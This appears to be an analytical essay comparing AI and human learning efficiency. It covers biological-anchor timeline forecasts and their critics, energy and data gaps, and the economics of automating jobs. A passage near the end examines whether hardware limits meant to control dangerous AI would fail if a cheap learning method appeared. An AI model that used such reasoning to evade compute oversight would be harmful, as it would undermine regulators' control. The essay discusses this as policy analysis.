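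Crox put the measured rates into a related model by Tom Davidson, which also accounts for AI speeding up AI research, and the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. That result also depends on how much computation AGI is assumed to need. A detailed update of Davidson's model that also reached 2030 cut this requirement from 10^36 to 10^32 FLOP, on the grounds that AI could already do some AI research tasks. At the update's growth rate of 12-fold a year, that reduction equals nearly four years of growth.

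The diagnosis also assumes that algorithmic progress is threefold a year. If it is instead 1.57-fold, as Patel's experiment found, the medium-horizon date becomes 2034, and Cotra's figure of 1.3 looks like a much smaller mistake.

Some people think the original date may still be right. Cotra was forecasting AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI, and one defender of the report still expects such AI around 2045.

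### Was the method wrong, or only an input?

The best-known critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the 1990s. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. He argues that forecasters can graph the first but don't know the other two, and can't infer them from the brain because evolution built it very differently than AI researchers do their systems.

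Yudkowsky pointed out that the brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People know that brains and chips use power too differently for that forecast to make sense. He thought that anyone who understood how brains and future AIs use computation would find comparing the amounts they use just as useless.

This is a good argument against assuming that AGI will appear as soon as machines match the brain's resources, and Moravec's dates support it. It is a weaker argument against Cotra's forecast, which mostly used the brain to estimate the size of a model and relied on experiments with neural networks to estimate the computation needed to train it.

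Yudkowsky also argued that estimates based on today's methods will usually be too high, because researchers learn more every year and rarely forget it, so the computation needed to build an AGI with known methods can only fall. Cotra's model did include algorithmic progress, but he doubted that a steady rate could describe it. At her rate, 2006 methods should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 by using about 50 times as much computation. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, which supports his doubts.

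Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions the report did not make. His Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepted most of the specific criticisms and defended the method as a way to set limits on the date of transformative AI. Training one enormous model is a brute-force route to transformative AI, so the year it becomes affordable is a rough latest date, and somebody may find a cheaper route first. Events have fit this reading, but it was little help to anyone who took 2050 as the middle of the range.

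The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the elaborate model depended essentially on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, even a rerun of evolution eventually becomes affordable. This objection has mattered little so far, because companies bought more computation largely by spending more. He also briefly warned readers not to put much trust in the forecast of algorithmic progress, which is the input that turned out to be wrong.

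Alexander tested the forecast's sensitivity in 2022. He changed the weights and assumed lower spending, a slower fall in chip prices and faster algorithmic progress, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. That small shift was weak evidence that the forecast was robust, because his changes partly offset each other. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, came closer to identifying the problem when he pointed out that Cotra had entered the price and algorithm trends as single numbers, with no uncertainty around them. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

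The retrospective treated the method as mostly sound, with one bad input. A critic replied in 2026 that Yudkowsky's objection still stood. Rough estimates work when every factor is roughly right. If five factors are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the product is typically off by less than fivefold. Rough estimates fail when one factor is irrelevant to the question, as the critic thought the number of prehistoric nematodes was. Astral Codex Ten had noted that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving nearly the same answer as the medium-horizon anchor alone. The critic saw no reason to trust the medium-horizon anchor when the same process had produced such strange extremes.

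Alexander and the critic also disagreed about whether AI development had changed in a way that Cotra's framework could not describe. Since 2024, models have improved partly by reasoning for longer before they answer. GPT-5 used only about three times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had used about 100 times as much as their predecessors. The critic thought this was the kind of shift that Yudkowsky had predicted, while Alexander thought it was too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude.

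The critic is right that growth in training computation no longer accounts for all of the progress. But Cotra's framework was useful in 2026 because she had written down every assumption, including the ones she had hardly researched, so its fault can be found and corrected. Yudkowsky's approach gives no date to check beyond a half-serious even bet on 2030.

### How much more efficient could AI become?

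Forecasters can also use the brain as proof that AI has room to improve, without predicting a date. Training Grok 4 took 89,000 times as much energy as a brain uses in twenty years. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, training took about 800 times as many operations as the brain performs in that time, and each operation took about 110 times as much energy, including the data centre's overhead. Better algorithms could close the gap in operations, and better hardware could close the gap in energy per operation.

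The sizes of the hardware and algorithmic gaps both depend on the estimate that the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s. If the brain does 10^17, Grok 4 used only about eight times as many operations as a person, and hardware accounts for nearly all of the difference in energy. If the brain does 10^13, the hardware is already as efficient as the brain, and better algorithms could cut energy use by a factor of about 80,000. The total energy gap doesn't depend on the FLOP/s estimate, and is more certain than either part, because it comes from the brain's measured watts and an estimate of Grok 4's electricity use.

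The comparison depends even more on whether evolution counts as part of human learning. Grok 4's training used hundreds of times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, but 200 trillion times less than Cotra's estimate for evolution. The lifetime figure is a fair target only for a learner that starts with what evolution gave the brain, so Forethought's prediction that AI systems will quickly close the gap in data efficiency depends on finding a substitute for that inheritance.

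The brain's efficiency may not be the limit either. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. Other estimates range from no gap to a factor of a hundred million, so a large gap is plausible but not established.

He also pointed out that neurons are slow. Few fire more than 200 times a second, so anything a person recognizes at a glance must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by doing vast numbers of things at once. A fast serial chip can imitate a parallel machine, but a parallel machine often can't imitate a fast serial chip, because some calculations need the result of one step before they can start the next. There should therefore be tasks, such as long multiplication, for which a chip needs far fewer operations than a brain. Nobody knows how many of the skills that make up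 general intelligence are like this.

### Does the energy gap put superintelligence out of reach?

The same gap has led others to the opposite conclusion. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, the 2023 paper that compared the brain with the Frontier supercomputer, argues that an AI more intelligent than people but far less energy-efficient would need more power than a highly industrialized country has. It adds that human achievements come from whole societies, so a superintelligence would have to outdo many brains, which multiplies the energy needed. The paper concludes that superintelligence is very unlikely in the foreseeable future on present kinds of hardware.

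The argument assumes that a machine must use many times the brain's energy to do the brain's work. Later measurements of AI at work do not fit that assumption. Even at 130 Wh for each hour of human work, the top of the rough range for coding agents, a one-gigawatt data centre could do the work of nearly 8 million people at once. Companies are building data centres of that size, and a large country's grid supplies hundreds of gigawatts.

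AI has also matched people on some tasks while using far more energy, as GPT-6 Astra probably did on the ARC games. OpenAI could reach that level without waiting for efficient chips because somebody was willing to pay for the electricity.

Nobody has built a system that outperforms whole societies, so events have not tested the paper's conclusion directly. But they have undermined its inference that an inefficient machine is impossible. Energy limits how many copies of an expensive model a company can run. If an AI doing one person's work drew 100 kilowatts, a thousand times the power of a human body, a one-gigawatt data centre could replace only 10,000 people. That would seriously limit how much AI could transform an economy, but 10,000 tireless researchers would still be a larger staff than most AI companies have.

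## Does transformative AI need human-like efficiency?

An AI company can waste a lot of data and electricity on training a model and still profit, because it can copy the trained model. *The data black hole at the center of AI* imagines a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the student would reach retirement age early in the reading and could only work on one project at a time. It makes sense for a model, because many chips can share the reading and the trained model can use the skill in billions of sessions.

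### When wasteful training pays

Automating a job pays when the wages saved exceed everything the company spends on the AI. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, count the cost of engineers, training data, training computation and running the model, and allow for people keeping part of the work. A simplified version of their condition is

break-even hours = (engineers + data + training) ÷ (share of work automated × hourly wage − hourly running cost)

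Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in early 2026, collected some of the prices from 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that sell the labs training exercises. An exercise that software can grade usually costs $200 to $2,000 to write. A faithful replica of a workplace program such as Slack, for a model to practise in, can cost about $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that a model uses about $2,400 of computation practising each exercise.

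Suppose a company wants to automate an office job with 10,000 exercises at $1,000 each, ten replica programs and $3 million of engineers' time. Including computation, the total is $40 million. If a worker costs $35 an hour, the AI takes over 80% of the work, and running it costs $5 for each hour of the job, the company saves $23 an hour. It breaks even after 1.7 million hours, or 870 years of full-time work. The next table varies the number of exercises the model needs and keeps everything else the same.

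| Exercises needed | Upfront cost | Worker-years to break even | Payback if 100,000 people do the job | Payback if 1,000 people do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $6.3 million | 140 | Half a day | 7 weeks |
| 10,000 | $40 million | 870 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000,000 | $3.4 billion | 74,000 | 9 months | 74 years |

Making a learner 100 times more efficient has almost no effect on the decision to train it for a common job, but it can determine whether anyone trains it for a rare one. The example leaves out pretraining, which serves every job, and assumes that employers adopt the system immediately and that the exercises teach the job.

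Li and colleagues found a similar effect of scale in computer vision, for which they could estimate how accuracy depends on data and computation. They added up what American workers earn for visual work that AI could technically do. Automation would be worthwhile for only 10.8% of that pay if every firm built its own system, but for 99.6% if one system served the whole economy. The 99.6% is an upper limit, since it assumes that workers with the same occupation and task need the same system everywhere. Some work would stay expensive to automate even if systems were shared across an industry. For example, zoologists spend about 13% of their time on visual tasks, but these involve telling apart more than 250 kinds of thing, and AI would be worth using for less than half of that time.

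Running costs seem to matter little to the businesses that already use AI. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that, among the tasks companies automate through Anthropic's paid interface, the more expensive ones tend to be more common. Computing tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks but account for far more use. However, tasks that are too expensive to automate would not appear in this data.

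### What inefficient learners already do

Models that learned from tens of trillions of tokens now do work that takes skilled people days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) estimates that the best public models can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, though most of the tasks involve software. In the same month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software that checked every step, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). No training set contained that proof, so a very inefficient learner can still produce something new.

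Programming and mathematics are unusual, though, because a computer can check the answers. Developers can give a model as many exercises as they want, and its inefficient learning costs them only money. The case that AI needs to learn more like a person depends on how much other work they can turn into exercises that a computer can check.

### Work that is hard to practise in advance

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the answer depends more on the job than on the AI. Much of what analysts and accountants do is common enough for developers to train on directly. The essay counts software engineering among the jobs that regularly produce problems unlike anything in the training data. Patel would bet that employers will want more human software engineers in 2028 than they did in mid-2026, largely because AI makes each one more useful.

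Some jobs produce hardly any recorded data. Yarrow Bouchard's Effective Altruism Forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* gives several examples. Nearly all psychotherapy sessions go unrecorded for privacy reasons, which makes the work hard to teach even to people. Governments and companies negotiate in private, and a factory may use a tool that appears in no video.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues more broadly that for most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Code is the big exception, because the text a programmer writes is the work itself. Reed compares training AI for other jobs on this material to teaching a chess program with commentary but no games. Reed thinks AI now has as little to learn from for most work as it would have for programming if the internet had never existed.

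The shortage is clearest in physical work. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours. So the robots are already good enough to do useful work, but they lack a controller that learns as fast as a person. AI still cannot do complex, open-ended tasks with robots, even after training on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations.

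People also learn while they work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) notes that developers build skills such as using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel into their models, and argues that this would be pointless if they were close to an AI that learns as people do. Patel also complains that when he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions become useful only after it has seen him rewrite several paragraphs, and it loses that understanding when the session ends. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that he thinks Patel could fix much of this by putting more work into his tools. That seems right for a writing style, which a file of examples can convey, but a new employee also learns things that nobody thought to write down.

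### Does the gap put AGI far off?

Bouchard concludes that AGI is a long way off, and in November 2025 put the chance of it arriving before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. Bouchard defines general intelligence as requiring fast learning from little data, so even a very large set of skills would not count if they were acquired slowly. The main example is AlphaStar, which Bouchard says played 60,000 years of StarCraft against itself. That is more than 2,500 times the 23 years a professional would have played by practising 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. A calculation from DeepMind's reported training speeds gives 13,300 years, or about 570 times as much as the professional. Some top players suspect that AlphaStar stopped rising in the rankings because its opponents met it often enough to learn its weaknesses, while it was no longer learning theirs.

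Bouchard argued that more computation will not make up the difference. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning by the same factor again as companies already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Developers have no data for many skills, and most real work keeps changing, so a system with fixed skills falls behind. Bouchard also argued that language models generalize so poorly that none had produced a correct new idea in any academic field.

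That last point is now out of date. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. It reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Slow training also does not always mean slow learning afterwards, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC games show. Ord's figure is a good argument against closing the gap by brute force, but the computation needed for a given level of performance has been falling severalfold a year, so developers need not rely on brute force alone.

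Even if Bouchard were right about the whole gap and AI always needed 100 times as much data as people, under the break-even condition companies could still automate any job where the data, training and running costs came to less than the wages. People would keep the work where those costs were too high, or where circumstances changed faster than developers could retrain a model. That could be a lot of work, and Bouchard's examples of missing data are a good guide to where it would be.

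In a forum exchange in October 2025, Bouchard conceded that an AI able to drive cars, load dishwashers and work on an assembly line, but not to do science, would be economically transformative without being AGI. Bouchard doubted that inefficient learners could manage even driving, though Waymo's driverless service is evidence against this. The argument therefore applies much more to AGI, which is defined by learning, than to transformative AI, which is defined by its effects. It also doesn't predict when AGI will arrive. Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists data efficiency among six problems that basic research has yet to solve, and calls it impossible to say whether AGI is 30 years away or 120.

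### Or does it mean a cheap method is waiting?

Steven Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that present methods lack something basic, but expects AI to become powerful very quickly once someone discovers it. The human cortex already runs a learning method that let people invent farming and rockets, so such a method exists. Byrnes thinks it must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the genome. He guesses that once someone works it out, a single gaming graphics card will be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch.

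His *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* bases the guess on the brain, whose computation it treats as an upper bound on what a machine would need. Byrnes lowers Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate of that computation to about 10^14 FLOP/s. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. For memory, he argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 GB, which would fit on the card.

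The memory step looks the weakest. A network may need far more memory while it runs than a compact summary of what it has learned would take up, just as a computer usually has to unpack a compressed file before using it. At one byte per synapse, the brain would fill 100 TB, about 4,000 times the 24 GB on an RTX 4090. Training on one card also seems doubtful. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs 6 × 10^23 FLOP in twenty years, which would take one card about 230 years. Byrnes has also suggested that the new method would need a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of PaLM's computation would take one card about a year, but even Byrnes's own lower estimate of the brain's speed implies 25 times that much computation over a twenty-year upbringing.

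If Byrnes is right anyway, progress would be sudden. A few researchers publishing experiments on toy problems could make the discovery, and their system could overtake the largest companies' models before most people had heard of it. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake. But he argues that neglected ideas can develop quickly, since language models went from obscure papers in 2018 to solving olympiad mathematics problems seven years later. Bouchard replied that those seven years did not produce AGI.

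Byrnes also doubted that language models would find the new method themselves. He expected them to be useful research tools and little more. In 2025 he gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have an elegant answer but that people had long failed to solve. A language model has since helped to prove it, which makes his doubt harder to defend.

### Would limits on computing power still work?

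Some proposals for controlling dangerous AI rely on training needing huge amounts of hardware. A government can monitor large data centres or restrict sales of advanced chips, but it cannot monitor everyone with a gaming computer. If Byrnes is right, such limits would fail when they were most needed.

The June 2026 argument that unfair comparisons explain most of the data gap leads to the opposite conclusion about hardware. Most known ways of saving data, including those in the NanoGPT Slowrun, use more computation. According to the argument, researchers will probably run out of exceptions such as starting with cellular automata, and training an AGI would take at least a thousand times the computation that the best gaming card can provide, so limits on training would still work. Limits on running a model are less certain to work, since a trained AGI might fit on one card.

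The evidence supports this trade-off for known methods. It says less about Byrnes's claim, which concerns a method nobody has found.

Even without such a discovery, limits on computation could become much less effective. On Carlsmith's central estimate, learning as efficiently as a brain would take 230 gaming cards running for a year. At $1,600 each, the cards would cost about $370,000, which is far more than Byrnes's single card but well within a small company's budget. Ordinary progress could also weaken the limits. If the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 4 × 10^23 in five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering a limit to do more than delay the spread of a dangerous ability.

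### Automating AI research first

*The data black hole at the center of AI* describes how AI companies plan to handle work that they cannot cover with training data. They would use today's inefficient methods to automate AI research, then have the automated researchers find a method that learns as efficiently as people do.

The plan starts at what Forethought calls AI-human parity. A company reaches it when its AI systems working alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers would without any AI developed after 2020. This is parity in research output, not efficiency. Forethought expects the AI systems to reach it because they are fast, numerous and knowledgeable, even though they would still need far more data than a person to learn something new. Because their strengths would complement people's, the two together might make ten times as much progress as the people alone.

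Inefficiency would then matter more to the company. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of human-written explanations and programs, but a technique that AI had just invented would have none. The systems could again fall behind people in understanding new techniques, even ones they had invented, until they had written a large body of practice material. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". It thinks this and the difficulty of improving on human-quality data are together unlikely to make the process take more than twice as long.

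The first step, automating research, might itself require better learning. Bouchard calls research one of the most changeable jobs there is, and doubts that a system unable to adapt from a little data could do it. Forethought concedes that developers have plenty of data on coding but much less on judging which experiments are worth running, and that this could significantly delay automation. But an AI company can watch its own research closely and build training exercises wherever its models fail, which it cannot do for psychotherapy.

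Reed objects that an algorithm needing a thousandth as much data would still have nothing to learn from if no data exists for a job. He also thinks automated researchers in a data centre could not tell whether a new learning method works in the real world, because they could only check it against tests. In his view, AI will have to gain most abilities slowly, by doing real jobs for real customers.

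Forethought thinks that learning methods carry over to new subjects much better than trained networks do. The algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, but a network trained on one cannot play the other. Forethought suggests that the missing data could be collected. If 1,000 people in an occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share what makes them competitive, but Forethought expects enough of them to share it for AI to be able to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the rapid improvement in software.

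Reed's point is strongest against an AI that becomes good at everything while being trained entirely in a data centre. It is weaker against one that starts without data about a job and learns by doing it, as a new employee does. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need access to each workplace, but not a long history of recordings from it.

On this path, AI would match people in learning efficiency only after the systems that set off the transformation existed. By Forethought's estimate, the economic change would still be about a year away, and a company might be keeping the breakthrough secret. Someone waiting for AI to learn from as little data as a child does would get almost no warning.

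### Which kinds of parity matter?

| Comparison | Does transformative AI need parity? | Would parity be enough? | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training energy | No, if enough people use the model | No | Late for leading models, which keep growing |
| Running energy | Only roughly, and only if AI is to do a large share of all work | No | Already close on many office tasks |
| Lifetime data | No, for work that developers can turn into exercises | Only at an adult's full range of skills, and if running the AI is cheap | Late, and perhaps sudden |
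| Practice on a new task | Yes, for work that nobody can prepare for | Nearly, if it held for whole jobs and running the AI is cheap | Early on short digital tasks, later on jobs |

The price of electricity puts only a loose limit on how much energy an AI can use. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an AI would have to use 350 kWh to do an hour's work before its electricity cost as much as a worker paid $35 an hour. That is 3,500 times the energy the worker's body uses in an hour. The supply of electricity is a tighter limit. If AIs used ten times as much power as a human body, replacing 100 million workers at once would take 100 GW, which a large country could supply. Rough estimates for coding agents are already below ten times a body's power.

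Whether parity would be enough depends on how broad the matched skills are. An AI that could do everything an adult can would be transformative whether it had learned from 135 million words or 30 trillion. Parity on a narrow skill shows much less. For example, language models that match people on basic grammar after reading about as much as a child hears have had no economic effect.

The amount of practice humans and AI need on a new task is the comparison most relevant to employers, because every new employee has to learn the job. GPT-6 Astra matched the median tester on the ARC games in September 2026, but economic growth did not visibly jump, so parity on short puzzles is not enough for transformative AI. An AI that could learn a job over several months from the same instructions and mistakes as a new employee, and cost less than the wage, could replace people even in occupations too small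 to repay the cost of thousands of training exercises.
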